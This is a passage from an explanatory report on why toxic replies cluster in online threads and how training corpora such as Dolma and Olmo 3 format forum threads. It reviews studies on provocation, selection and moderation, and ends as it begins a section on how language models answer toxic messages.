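Yue also measured depth slopes for conversations that other researchers had collected and labeled. The table gives the change in the labeled share, in percentage points.

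| Conversations and label | Per reply level, all comments | Per reply level, within threads | Per doubling of thread size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, hate speech | −2.52 | +1.02 | −10.30 |
| Gab, hate speech | −1.95 | +5.67 | −11.98 |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | +3.74 | +7.27 | −2.51 |

On Reddit and on Gab, a lightly moderated social network, hate speech becomes less common with depth across all comments but more common with depth within individual threads. Both can be true when short threads have a higher share of hateful comments than long ones. Suppose half the comments in short threads are hateful, while the share in long threads rises from 10% at the top to 15% at depth 5. Comments near the top come from both kinds of thread, so the overall share there is between 10% and 50%. Comments at depth 5 come only from long threads, so the share there is 15%. If short threads supply enough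 of the comments near the top, the overall share falls with depth even though the share within long threads rises.

The within-thread slopes are the best evidence of escalation in any of these datasets, but they come from threads that researchers found by searching for hateful keywords, not from typical conversations on Reddit or Gab. One hateful comment makes up a larger share of a short thread than of a long one, which helps to explain why the share of hate speech falls steeply with thread size. The search could also affect where hateful comments appear within a thread, so the rise inside threads may not be typical.

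### Negative comments as a way to stand out

A thread can become more negative without anyone retaliating. In *Differentiation Drives the Erosion of Positivity on Social Media*, Mao, Leong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.05 billion comments from 2,150 Reddit communities and found that comments became more negative as threads went on and as communities grew older. They argue that people want to say something new, and that positive remarks run out first because there are fewer different ways to praise than things to criticize.

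Joshua Conrad Jackson, one of the researchers, gave an example when interviewed in *Does vitriol make you feel special?* (Boles, 2026). If the top comment about a film is "I liked it", other people can add little except what they disliked. The Reddit data fit this account in that the more negative comments were less similar in meaning to what people had already said. This difference statistically accounted for part of the trend.

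The trend was strongest in threads that started positive. If escalating retaliation caused the trend, the steepest decline would follow a hostile opening. But this pattern is weak evidence that commenters wish to stand out, because an unusually positive thread has more room to become negative. In the two-state chain, too, a branch that opens with a civil comment gets worse and one that opens with a toxic comment gets better.

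An experiment with 4,000 participants provides better evidence. It simulated a social media discussion over several generations, with later participants adding to what earlier ones had written. The discussions became more negative only when the researchers rewarded participants for being unique. This shows that a wish to be different can make a discussion more negative, but it doesn't show how much of the trend on Reddit comes from that wish.

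A comment can be negative without being toxic. "The second half drags" criticizes a film but is unlikely to drive anyone out of the discussion. Mao and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with the flat trends in toxicity, since a thread can fill up with complaints while the share of insults stays the same. Jackson also mentioned Godwin's Law, the saying that as an online discussion grows longer, the probability of a comparison to Hitler or the Nazis approaches one. Researchers who tested it found it was not true.

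### Conversations that do derail

Average toxicity can stay flat as threads go on while some threads get much worse and others calm down. Researchers who study derailment, in which a civil conversation turns hostile, collect the threads that got worse.

Conversations Gone Awry is a widely used collection of discussions between Wikipedia editors. According to *Using Sentiment Information for Preemptive Detection of Toxic Comments in Online Conversations* (Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury, 2020), its creators used Perspective to find discussions that might contain toxicity and kept those whose first two messages were civil. They then paired each discussion that derailed with one from the same page that stayed civil. The collection has 1,270 paired conversations, which average 4.6 messages.

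The opening of a conversation gives only a slight indication of whether it will derail. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury trained a model to predict which of two paired conversations would derail, based on the first two messages of each. It was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Strongly negative words and the word "you" were among the warning signs.

Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub*, studied threads on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. They started with 404 threads that moderators had locked as too heated, off-topic or spam. A language model picked out possible toxic comments, and two of the researchers checked them. Excluding threads that opened with a toxic comment left 175 toxic threads, and the researchers added 27 more found in a comparison sample.

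The first toxic comment in these 202 threads typically came about six comments after the start. In 127 of them, an uncivil comment came earlier, most often one expressing bitter frustration, and the toxic comment typically followed two comments later. This resembles the workplace spiral, in which petty rudeness leads to something worse. In the other 75 threads, no uncivil comment came before the toxic one.

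To find out whether frustration tends to lead to toxicity, one would also need to know how often frustrated threads do not turn toxic. The 127 threads cannot show this, because the researchers chose them for having turned toxic. Imran and colleagues also conclude that toxicity often escalates, because 53% of the toxic threads had more than one toxic comment. But later toxic comments may be no worse than the first. Half of the threads had at least three comments after the first toxic one. If three later comments each had a steady 22% chance of being toxic, a second toxic comment would appear 53% of the time without any escalation.

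The way researchers choose derailed conversations can by itself make toxicity appear to rise as threads go on. Suppose every comment on a site has a 5% chance of being toxic, regardless of earlier comments, and every thread has five comments. A researcher keeps only threads that start with two civil comments and have at least one toxic comment later, and cuts each thread off after its first toxic comment. In this collection, the toxic share is 0% for the first and second comments, 35% for the third, 51% for the fourth and 100% for the fifth, even though the chance of a toxic comment on the site stays at 5% throughout.

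The Wikipedia collection works in much the same way. In the version Yue used, half of the 1,168 conversations end at a personal attack, and attacks make up 10.9% of the 5,340 comments. That is about 582 attacks, or almost exactly one for each conversation that derailed. This design concentrates attacks at the ends of conversations, which explains most or all of the steep rise with depth in the table. It also explains the fall with size, because one attack is a smaller share of a longer conversation.

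Derailment collections are useful for studying what happens just before a conversation turns hostile, but they cannot show how often conversations turn hostile. The comparison sample from GitHub gives a better idea. Imran and colleagues drew 723 other threads from the same projects, and only 27 (3.7%) contained a toxic comment. They excluded threads that moderators had marked as too heated, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, at least in projects that have already had one such argument.

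## Why toxic replies cluster: provocation, selection and topic

A toxic reply might appear under a toxic comment for at least four reasons. In Ana's thread, Carla may have called Bruno a moron because he had just insulted Ana, which is provocation. She may be rude to everyone and seek out threads where people are fighting, which is selection. The forum's members may be touchy about induction hobs or treat name-calling as normal, in which case the topic or the forum's norms would explain both insults. Finally, polite people may have chosen not to reply after reading Bruno's comment, so Carla's reply makes up a larger share of the replies.

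The whole gap that Saveski and colleagues found on Twitter could arise just from polite people staying silent. Suppose 100 people would reply to a civil tweet, 18 of them with toxic replies. If the tweet is an insult instead and half of the 82 polite people stay silent, 18 of the remaining 59 replies are toxic. The toxic share rises from 18% to 31% without the insult causing any toxic replies.

The explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions.

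| Explanation | If nobody had seen the toxic comment | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation | Fewer toxic replies | People are ruder after an insult than they are elsewhere |
| Selection | The same people are rude anyway, there or in another thread | Rude repliers are also rude in unrelated discussions |
| Topic or norms | The thread is about as toxic as before | Other branches under the same post are toxic too |
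| Silence | As many toxic replies, but more civil ones | Toxic comments get fewer civil replies |

The middle column describes an experiment. Researchers can add toxic comments to a discussion, or hide them, and see whether people write differently.

### Adding toxic comments

Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, paid 667 people to take a quiz and then discuss an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Half got an easy quiz, and half got a very hard one that put them in a bad mood. The first three comments under the article were either civil or hostile. The researchers ran eight separate discussions for each combination of quiz and comments, so that one outburst could not distort the results for a whole group. Two experts who did not know which group a post came from judged whether it was trolling. The table gives the share of participants'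 posts they labeled as trolling.

| Opening comments | After the easy quiz | After the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 35% | 49% |
| Hostile | 47% | 68% |

In the researchers' statistical model, hostile opening comments raised the odds of trolling by 68%, and the hard quiz raised them by 89%. Because trolling was common, these figures overstate the change in its share. Hostile comments multiplied that share by 1.34 after the easy quiz (47% ÷ 35%) and by 1.39 after the hard one (68% ÷ 49%). These are ratios of shares, like the reply risk ratio.

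This is good evidence of provocation. The researchers decided who saw which comments, so hostile people could not choose the hostile discussion. Everyone read the same article and had to post at least once, so differences in topic or in who stayed silent cannot explain the result. But the numbers are hard to apply to ordinary threads. Participants saw three hostile comments in a row, and the experts' definition of trolling included sarcasm and irrelevant remarks, which helps explain why a third of the posts counted as trolling even under the best conditions.

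The hostile comments attacked Clinton and the article's author, so the participants were also not defending themselves. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who already disliked the article felt freer to say so once others had. If so, the workplace model of two people trading grievances is a poor description of what happened. The discussions did not escalate either, since later posts were not significantly more likely to be trolling than earlier ones.

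### Hiding toxic comments

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the opposite change on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded what they saw and wrote. Then, without notice, it hid toxic text from half of them for six weeks. The cut-off was a Detoxify score of 0.3, meant to catch anything that three in ten raters would call toxic.

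The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The extension never hid a participant's own posts, so this drop came from a change in what people chose to write.

The fall is larger than direct provocation could easily explain. If the whole gap between 30% and 18% on Twitter were causal, and a toxic tweet affected only its own replies, hiding every toxic tweet would reduce the toxic share of replies from about 20.5% to 18%, a fall of 12%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid only some of the toxic content and saw a fall about twice as large. Their participants may have been unusually reactive, and the study measured an average score rather than the share of toxic replies. But the result could also mean that hostility affects people who merely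 scroll past it, by spoiling their mood or changing their idea of what is acceptable, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

Another possibility is that hiding a toxic post keeps people out of an argument they would otherwise have joined, so they write about something calmer. The researchers found that hiding toxic content left the mix of topics mostly unchanged, which makes this explanation less likely.

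Participants also spent less time on the platforms, about 9% less on Facebook. People who see fewer posts usually share fewer, including toxic ones. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports a large experiment in India, separates this effect from a change in people's taste for toxic posts and finds that seeing fewer posts explained more of the drop in toxic sharing than the change in taste did. Seeing fewer posts cannot explain the browser result in the same way, because someone who writes half as many posts in the same tone has the same average toxicity.

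Two much larger trials found no such effect. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyzed experiments on Nextdoor, a site where neighbors talk under their real names. Each experiment had 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor hid comments only after somebody had reported them, by which time many people had read them, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, the site scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%, but people wrote as many offensive posts and comments as before.

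Nextdoor had very little offensive content to hide, which would explain the apparent contradiction. In the second trial, about one in 1,750 of the posts and one in 400 of the comments that the control group viewed were offensive. The browser extension, with its lower cut-off, hid about one item in 14.

The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. Grüning and Katsaros estimate that it could reliably detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments, that is about 0.001 comments per user, while the average user wrote only about 0.002. The trial could therefore reliably detect only a fall of roughly half, and could easily have missed one of 25% or 30%. This makes the Nextdoor trials weak evidence against provocation, though they are strong evidence that hiding offensive content does not change how much people use the site.

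### How the targets respond

The experiments varied what people saw in general. Researchers have had to rely on observation to learn how people respond when they are the target.

*Twitter Users’ Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2023) examines 79,799 conversations from August and September 2021. In 10,953 of them, the user who posted the opening tweet received at least one toxic reply from someone else. Users who received toxic replies were more likely than other conversation starters to join in the conversation (60.3% compared with 47.4%) and to post toxic replies of their own. About 31% of the recipients showed no reaction, and 12.4% unfollowed someone who had been toxic to them.

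The difference in how often authors join in may have little to do with toxicity, since a long conversation gives strangers more chances to be rude and the author more chances to reply. After the researchers controlled for conversation structure and account type, toxic replies directly under the opening tweet were associated with less participation by the author, and toxic replies deeper in the tree with more. The order of events is also unclear because the study counts the author's toxic replies per conversation. An author who insulted people first and got insults back could look like one who retaliated.

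A later version, *Users’ Behavioral and Emotional Response to Toxicity in Twitter Conversations* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and colleagues, 2024), used propensity score matching, which estimates each author's chance of receiving toxic replies from traits such as topic and account activity, then compares authors with similar chances who did and did not receive them. Authors who received toxic replies were still more likely to reply toxically. This makes provocation more plausible, but matching balances only the traits researchers can measure, and a taste for arguments is hard to measure.

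Opposition seems to matter on Gab, though hostile people don't always need it to stay hostile. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) started with a thousand hateful posts and tracked what the same people wrote next, about 1.2 million posts in all. People became less toxic in the short term after receiving likes or supportive replies. After receiving dislikes, they were more hateful in their next post and over the following three months.

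Approval may not explain the drop in toxicity that followed it. The researchers started from hateful posts, and a person's next post after an unusually hateful one tends to be milder however others respond. Toxicity also fell when a post got no response, which fits this explanation. The rise after dislikes is more informative because it goes against that tendency. It fits retaliation, but dislikes were rare on Gab, and the posts that attracted them may have come from people who were already growing more extreme.

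### Rude people and silent people

Some people are consistently ruder than others, as the selection explanation requires. *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic* (Mamakos and Finkel, 2023) examines comments by 6.3 million Reddit users. About a million had commented at least five times both in politically one-sided communities and in neutral ones, such as forums about films or programming. Their toxicity in one kind of community correlated at 0.47 with their toxicity in the other. Among people with at least 20 comments in each, the correlation was 0.60.

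People who took part in partisan communities were also more toxic when talking about other things. In the average neutral community, those who commented in both left-wing and right-wing forums were 25.6% more toxic than those who commented in neither. Mamakos and Finkel followed the same users over time and found that earlier partisan activity explained almost none of the variation in their toxicity elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that partisan forums teach people to be rude in other forums, but it does not show whether an insult provokes the person who reads it.

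A difference of 25.6% is far too small to explain the clustering, even with perfect sorting. Suppose half of all threads contain only users who write toxic comments 18% of the time, and the other half only users who do so 22.6% of the time. If users don't react to each other, the reply risk ratio is 1.02. To produce the ratio found on Twitter without any reactions, the two rates would have to be about 6.5% and 34.4%, as in the earlier example. Individual users may well differ by that much, but they would also have to sort themselves into threads very thoroughly.

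A small group of trolls probably could not produce the clusters of toxic replies. Avalle and colleagues found that extremely toxic users are rare. Cheng and colleagues analyzed 16.5 million comments posted on CNN's website in 2012 and 2013, and found that people with no earlier flagged comments wrote 26% of the comments that readers flagged as abusive.

The CNN data also suggest that some rudeness is temporary. Cheng and colleagues compared people who had just had a comment flagged for the first time with others from the same discussion who had written equally many comments and never had one flagged. When the two groups next joined a discussion, on a different article, readers flagged 4.6% of the first group's comments and 2.1% of the second group's. The risk was highest for people who commented again within five minutes and lower for those who waited longer. A fixed personality trait would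 not fade in ten minutes, but the pattern could also arise because impulsive people return soonest.

Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict which comments readers would flag, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Predictions based on the five preceding comments scored 0.74, and those based on the commenter's identity scored 0.66. Cheng and colleagues conclude that trolling depends more on the situation than on the person. That seems right, but the situation includes the topic and the crowd as well as provocation, and a flagged comment just above is evidence about all three.

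Some evidence also links perceived toxicity to silence. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, set up six private Reddit communities in June 2024 and invited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 participants commented, writing 5,819 comments in total. Those who followed the discussions without commenting were more likely to see them as toxic and disrespectful. Among those who commented, people who saw the discussions as toxic wrote more.

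We would expect this pattern if hostility silences some people and energizes others, but it is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned payments for commenting and reminders to be civil, and neither changed how toxic the comments were. They did not randomly assign toxicity, which was very low throughout. People who argue a lot may see more hostility because they take part in more hostile exchanges, and individual impressions of toxicity correlated at only 0.15 with the group's measured toxicity. The study also doesn't show that heavy commenters were ruder than others, which would have to be true for other people's silence to raise the share of toxic comments.

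If insults silence people, toxic comments should get fewer replies than civil ones. In Shankaran and Sharma's Reddit data, about 21% of comments were toxic, but toxic posts and comments received only 17% of the replies. The difference is consistent with this, but most opening posts are civil, and opening posts attract many replies for other reasons.

### Comparing comments under the same article

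Topic is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can compare threads about the same thing. Yue found that 36% of the clustering was between news articles. Among comments under a single article, the reply risk ratio is still about 1.75, compared with 2.39 overall. Differences between articles account for the remaining factor of about 1.37 (2.39 ÷ 1.75).

Changing the labeler affects this split less than it affects the ratio. The same calculation gives a between-article share of about 35% with Haiku's labels and about 40% with Detoxify's, although the two labelers give very different ratios.

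The 36% could overstate or understate the effect of topic. Selection and provocation would both add to the differences between articles, since hostile people may choose certain articles and an early insult may turn a whole comment section hostile. But topic can also produce clustering within an article, as when a thread under an article about a bus lane turns into an argument about immigration.

CNN's comments show a similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues paired discussions on the same broad topic, of the same length and from the same day of the week. In each pair, readers had flagged the first comment in only one discussion. Later in the discussion, readers flagged 3.1% of comments where the first had been flagged and 1.7% where it had not. These figures exclude comments by the person who wrote the first comment, everyone who replied to it, and anyone with an earlier flagged or deleted comment,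 so the difference does not come from direct retaliation or from known troublemakers.

But one crime story can be more inflammatory than another, so the researchers also compared two threads under the same article. When readers had flagged a thread's opening comment, they flagged 9.6% of the later comments by other people, compared with 5.9% in the thread whose opening comment had not been flagged. The ratio, 1.63, is close to Yue's 1.75, even though the site and the labeler were different.

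Toxic replies therefore still cluster among comments on the same article. Some of this clustering is probably due to provocation, which the experiments show does happen, but nobody has measured how much. Selection may also contribute, because people choose which thread to join. On CNN, the labels may add to the clustering too, because a reader who flags one comment is likely to read on and flag others nearby.

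### What the cause means for a fixed corpus

On a live platform, what moderation can achieve depends on why toxic replies cluster. If insults provoke insults, hiding one early prevents others. But people have already written everything in a training corpus, so deleting Bruno's comment from it cannot prevent Carla's reply.

Deleting only the provoking comments can make the remaining text slightly worse. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 Twitter replies answer toxic tweets. At the rates Saveski and colleagues found, 600 of those 2,000 replies are toxic, as are 1,440 of the other 8,000. Suppose also that a filter removes the toxic parent tweets but misses the toxic replies, perhaps because they are subtler, and the developers attach each orphaned reply to a civil tweet further up the thread. All 2,040 toxic replies now follow civil tweets, so the toxic share of replies to civil tweets rises from 18% to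 20.4%. A model trained on this corpus would learn to be rude to civil comments slightly more often.

A filter that also catches the replies will avoid this, but it has to find each one. The 25% to 30% reduction in the browser experiment came from people not writing certain things, so developers can't expect a similar extra reduction from filtering old threads. Only moderation on the platform before they collected the text could produce one.

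A model learns the pattern whatever its cause, but it relies less on the insult when the text reveals the topic. If a training document includes the news article above its comments, the article could therefore account for part of the 36%.

The cause also affects how much of a conversation a filter should examine. If provocation dominates, toxicity comes in pairs of comment and reply, and the rest of the thread is much like any other, so a filter can concentrate on the pair. If topic or selection dominates, an insult is mainly a sign that the whole thread is hostile, and comments in other branches are suspect even if nobody there saw the insult. It then makes more sense to judge whole threads or forums.

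Developers need to know where the toxicity is, and they can measure that without settling what causes it. In news comments, toxicity varies both between and within articles, which suggests that filtering at either level alone is not enough. Dropping the worst articles would reduce the differences between articles, but toxic replies would still cluster under the articles that remained. Dropping only the partisan communities on Reddit would have a similar limit, because the people who are most toxic there also comment in communities about films and programming, and those comments would stay in the corpus.

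## How reply threads become training documents

Developers have to turn a reply tree into plain text before a model can train on it, and the format they choose determines which text comes before each reply. In Ana's thread, Bruno and Emil replied to Ana, and Carla and Dev replied to Bruno, so there are four links between a reply and its parent. The table shows what happens to those links in five formats. The third column gives the text before Dev's patient reply, which is all a model can use to predict it.

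| Format | Documents | Text before Dev's reply | Links that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened web page | One: Ana, Bruno, Carla, Dev, Emil | Ana, Bruno, Carla | Parents and replies share a page, but nothing marks the links |
| Atomic format | Five, one per comment | Nothing | None |
| Single branch as dialogue | Three: Ana–Bruno–Carla, Ana–Bruno–Dev, Ana–Emil | Ana, Bruno | All four |
| Context and response pair | Four, one per reply, each with the comments above it | Ana, Bruno | All four |
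| Full tree | One, with indentation to show depth | Ana, Bruno, Carla | All four |

Developers flatten the pages a web crawler collects by stripping out the code and keeping the text, which usually removes the indentation that shows who answered whom. If the cookery forum prints each reply below the comment it answers, Carla's insult still directly follows Bruno's. But Dev's reply follows Carla's, so he seems to be answering her, and Emil's remark about the clock follows Dev's comment about electricity bills. Only two of the four neighbouring pairs are real exchanges. On a page that puts the newest comments first, the model would have to predict Bruno's insult from Carla's answer to it.

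How much this blurs the pattern depends on why toxic replies cluster. On Twitter, the toxic share was 12 percentage points higher among replies to toxic comments than among replies to civil ones. If only the parent comment affects whether a reply is toxic, each extra link between two comments multiplies that gap by 0.12. The gap is 1.4 points for Carla and Dev, who are two links apart through Bruno, and 0.2 points for Dev and Emil, who are three links apart. The average over the four neighbouring pairs is 6.4 points, about half the true 12.

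If some threads are more heated than others but commenters don't react to each other, the gap stays at 12 points for every pair of comments, regardless of their order on the page. Flattening therefore preserves the overall hostility of a thread better than it preserves signs that one comment provoked another. A model may still recover some of the links between comments and replies, because it processes everything earlier on the page and people often name or quote the person they are answering.

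Storing each branch as a dialogue keeps every link but repeats the shared comments. Ana's post appears three times and Bruno's insult twice. Each comment appears once for every branch that includes it, so an insult with 50 direct replies, none of them answered, would appear in 50 documents. Context and response pairs avoid this problem if developers train the model to predict only the response. Carla's and Dev's replies then count once each, and Bruno's insult counts once, as a response to Ana.

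A full tree has no repetition either, but Carla's insult comes before Dev's reply, so the model has to infer from the indentation that Dev was answering Bruno.

### Dolma's test of three formats

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fullest accounts by developers of what they do with threads. It describes an open training corpus, also called Dolma, of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its data as well as its models. Reddit supplies about 3% of the tokens, in 377 million documents. The researchers took the Reddit data from Pushshift, a project that archived Reddit and distributed monthly copies.

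The 378 million posts that the Dolma paper describes as its starting material are almost certainly what was left after filtering. The figure nearly matches the number of Reddit documents in the finished corpus. Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019), in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, counted 3.7 billion Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018 alone. Dolma covers 2005 to 2023, so its filters kept at most about one comment in ten.

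Soldaini and colleagues compared three ways of storing the threads:

- **Atomic content** is the atomic format.
- **Partial threads** join comments into dialogues up to a maximum depth but leave the opening post as a separate document. In Ana's thread, this would keep the links from Carla and Dev to Bruno and lose the two links to Ana, so Bruno's insult would come with no question before it.
- **Full threads** put the opening post and all the comments into one document, with indentation like that in computer code.

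The Dolma team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 150 billion tokens, then gave them eight tests of common sense, science and reading comprehension. The atomic format produced the best results, and Dolma uses it.

This doesn't show that the links themselves do any harm. Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting of the other two versions hurt the models, and that dialogues brought in more short and repetitive comments. They left the question for later work. A fairer test of the links would use the same comments in every version and join them with as little formatting as possible.

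Length may also have put full threads at a disadvantage. The test models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the average Reddit document in the finished corpus has about 236. Roughly nine comments of that size fit, so in a busy thread the models would see many replies without the comments they answered.

The comparison did not measure toxicity, and none of its eight tests involves answering a hostile message. The researchers also tracked how well their test models predicted text from various sources, including Gab and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for toxic content. But a model can predict hostile language well without becoming more hostile after an insult.

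A model trained on atomic documents would learn how common toxic replies are, but not which comments draw them. Some context would remain, because people sometimes quote the line they are answering.

### How Dolma's other rules break up threads

Dolma's filters would remove most of the links in a reply chain even if its documents were dialogues. The pipeline drops comments under 500 characters (roughly 100 words) and opening posts under 400. No tweet in the Twitter studies could have passed, because Twitter limited tweets to 280 characters at the time. In Ana's thread, only Dev's comment is likely to be long enough, and only if he went through his bills in detail. The length rule removes short insults and short thank-yous, but long rants pass it.

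Comments also need at least three more upvotes than downvotes. Soldaini and colleagues chose this rule partly because low scores are more common deep in a thread and on comments that lead to emotional arguments. The rule therefore removes more comments from deep in a thread, where long exchanges take place. But votes reflect the community's taste, so an insult it enjoyed can remain in the data.

The pipeline excludes posts removed by moderators, deleted by their authors or marked as unsuitable for under-18s. It also blocks 26,123 subreddits (Reddit communities) that Reddit had banned or that contained too much sexual or other "not safe for work" material. A classifier then removes individual sentences that it scores as toxic.

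These rules filter comments by their own properties or their community's, regardless of their place in the conversation. If a moderator removed Bruno's insult but left Carla's answer, Dolma would treat her answer like any other comment. If one comment in ten survives, independently of the others, only one surviving reply in ten still has its parent in the corpus. The true share is probably higher, because the filters remove whole communities and long comments may attract long replies.

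Dolma records which subreddit and thread each Reddit document came from. Researchers can use this to group comments from the same thread, but they would need the original Pushshift files to find out who answered whom.

### Corpora that keep the links

People who build chatbots need the links between comments and replies, because a chatbot has to learn what counts as an answer. Henderson and colleagues published scripts that turn Reddit threads into pairs of context and response. Each reply becomes a response, with the path of comments above it as the context. The scripts produced 727 million pairs from 3.7 billion comments in 256 million threads.

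The scripts keep a pair only if the response and the comment directly above it are both between 9 and 128 characters long. Earlier comments in the path can be longer, but the scripts cut them to 128 characters. If Carla's whole reply was "You moron", it would be just long enough. Dolma's minimum for comments is 500 characters, so every response in the 2019 collection is too short for Dolma. Even if both collections came from the same threads, the 2019 pairs would give a model far more examples of retaliation like Carla's, because they keep short replies together with the comments they answer, while Dolma stores each long comment on its own.

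The two collections also treat removed comments differently. Henderson and colleagues' scripts discard a pair if either text has been replaced with a deletion notice, so when a moderator removes an insult, direct replies to it also disappear from the dataset.

The links carry a lot of information. Henderson and colleagues gave their best model a comment and 100 possible replies, only one of them real. It picked the real reply 61.3% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing and about 27% for keyword matching. Much of its success probably came from recognising the topic, since the other 99 replies came from random conversations. The test does not measure how well a comment predicts the tone of its reply.

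Developers have also used linked threads to train general language models. According to Soldaini and colleagues, the developers of OPT, which Meta released in 2022, started with Reddit data that other researchers had prepared for a chatbot. They kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which reduced the dataset by 66%. Ana's thread has two branches tied for longest, one ending with Carla and the other with Dev. Only one would be kept, so the tie-break would decide whether the model was trained on the insulting reply to Bruno's insult or the patient one.

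A longest-chain rule also favors comments that received replies. In Shankaran and Sharma's Reddit data, toxic comments received a little less than their share of replies, so the rule might remove a slightly larger share of toxic comments than of civil ones. However, opening posts may explain the difference in replies.

Researchers make similar choices in smaller datasets:

- *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset for studying toxicity in context, cuts threads into single branches of at least three comments. Once it has used a comment in one branch, it removes that comment from the others. This prevents repetition, but if a rule like this kept Ana–Bruno–Carla, Dev's reply would lose its parent.
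- *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses comments from r/news, a Reddit community for news stories, and pairs each article with the comments that respond to it directly. These pairs can teach a model how people react to news, but they leave out every reply to another comment.
- *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection from a forum for AI agents, stores each comment with the identity of its parent and its replies nested beneath it. Anyone who uses it can rebuild the whole tree and choose a format later.

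The last approach is the most flexible because developers can split a stored tree into atomic documents but cannot reverse the split.

### Reddit in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has since changed how it uses Reddit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer family of models pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens from six sources: web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics papers, mathematical web pages, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks. The Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the larger collection these tokens come from, lists the same six. Pretraining therefore no longer includes the separate collection of Reddit comments that was in the original Dolma.

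Threads can still get in as web pages. About 76% of the pretraining mix comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in crawls from 2013 to 2024. The filters remove spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and text in other languages, but none targets forums, so flattened threads from Reddit or other sites probably remain. Their number is unknown because Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages by topic, not format, which puts a forum thread about cooking and a recipe together under "Food and Dining".

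Another step probably favors helpful threads over quarrels. A classifier scores each page for quality. The researchers then discard the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeat the best pages up to seven times. The classifier's training examples of good text include conversations with AI assistants and ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. A thread of patient answers resembles these examples more than an exchange of insults does. But the classifier scores whole pages, so an insult in an otherwise useful thread could be repeated along with the rest.

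Midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training, also uses Reddit data. The researchers selected academically relevant subreddits and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, turn opening posts and replies to them into multiple-choice questions with answers. These questions make up 5.9% of midtraining, or about 0.1% of all the text used to train the base model. In a trial, adding them to web pages raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about three points compared with training on web pages alone.

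Rewriting removes nearly everything that could teach a model about retaliation. It starts from an opening post and a comment, so it leaves out exchanges further down the thread, such as Carla's with Bruno. GPT-4o-mini also chooses the wording. If it rewrote Ana's post and a useful answer, the result might be a question about which metals work on an induction hob, but Bruno's comment contains no fact to ask about.

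Olmo 3's mathematical material similarly includes solutions to problems from a mathematics forum, which another model edited for clarity. In both cases the developers used the forum as a source of knowledge and replaced the conversation with a model's prose.

### What the large laboratories disclose

Olmo 3 is unusual in that outsiders can check its data. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what other developers had published by 2024 and found very little about forum data:

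| Model | What its developer disclosed |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (Google) | Sources include "conversational data", with no forum named |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Data came from the internet and third-party providers |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Data excluded Meta's own user data; sources not named |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Almost nothing |

The first LLaMA model, from 2023, was an exception because Meta listed the sources of its training data. It reported that 2% of the data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Meta did not publish a comparable list for the model's successor.

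Access to the forums has also become more restricted. Pushshift stopped distributing its Reddit archive after Reddit changed the terms of its data service in 2023. Copies still circulate, and researchers still use Pushshift data, as in the r/news dataset, which covers all of 2023. But recent threads are now harder for academics to get than for companies that can pay.

Reddit announced licensing agreements with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI in May 2024. Both give access to Reddit's data service, which supplies posts and comments with the links between them, so the two companies could rebuild complete reply trees, including the short replies that Dolma discarded. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had taken Reddit content for training without a licence, and Anthropic disputed the claims. Neither the agreements nor the lawsuit shows how any of these companies formats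 the threads it has.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how much forum text is in the training data for their current models, how they turn threads into linear text, at what stage of training the text appears, or whether any filter uses a comment's parent as context. A laboratory with full access to Reddit might train on complete arguments, on isolated comments, or on quiz questions that another model wrote from them.

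Outsiders can test how a finished model responds to insults, but those tests alone will not reveal which documents it learned the responses from. People trade insults in film and television subtitles as well as in forum threads, and Henderson and colleagues' repository also contains 316 million pairs of subtitle lines.

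## How language models answer toxic messages

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) provide the closest direct evidence that models learn reply patterns from online threads. They had two models add a reply to each of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. One was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft had trained on 147 million Reddit threads after removing those with offensive phrases. The other was GPT-3, a general model from OpenAI, which received each thread with a line identifying it as a Reddit conversation. Five crowd workers per thread judged which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with earlier ones.

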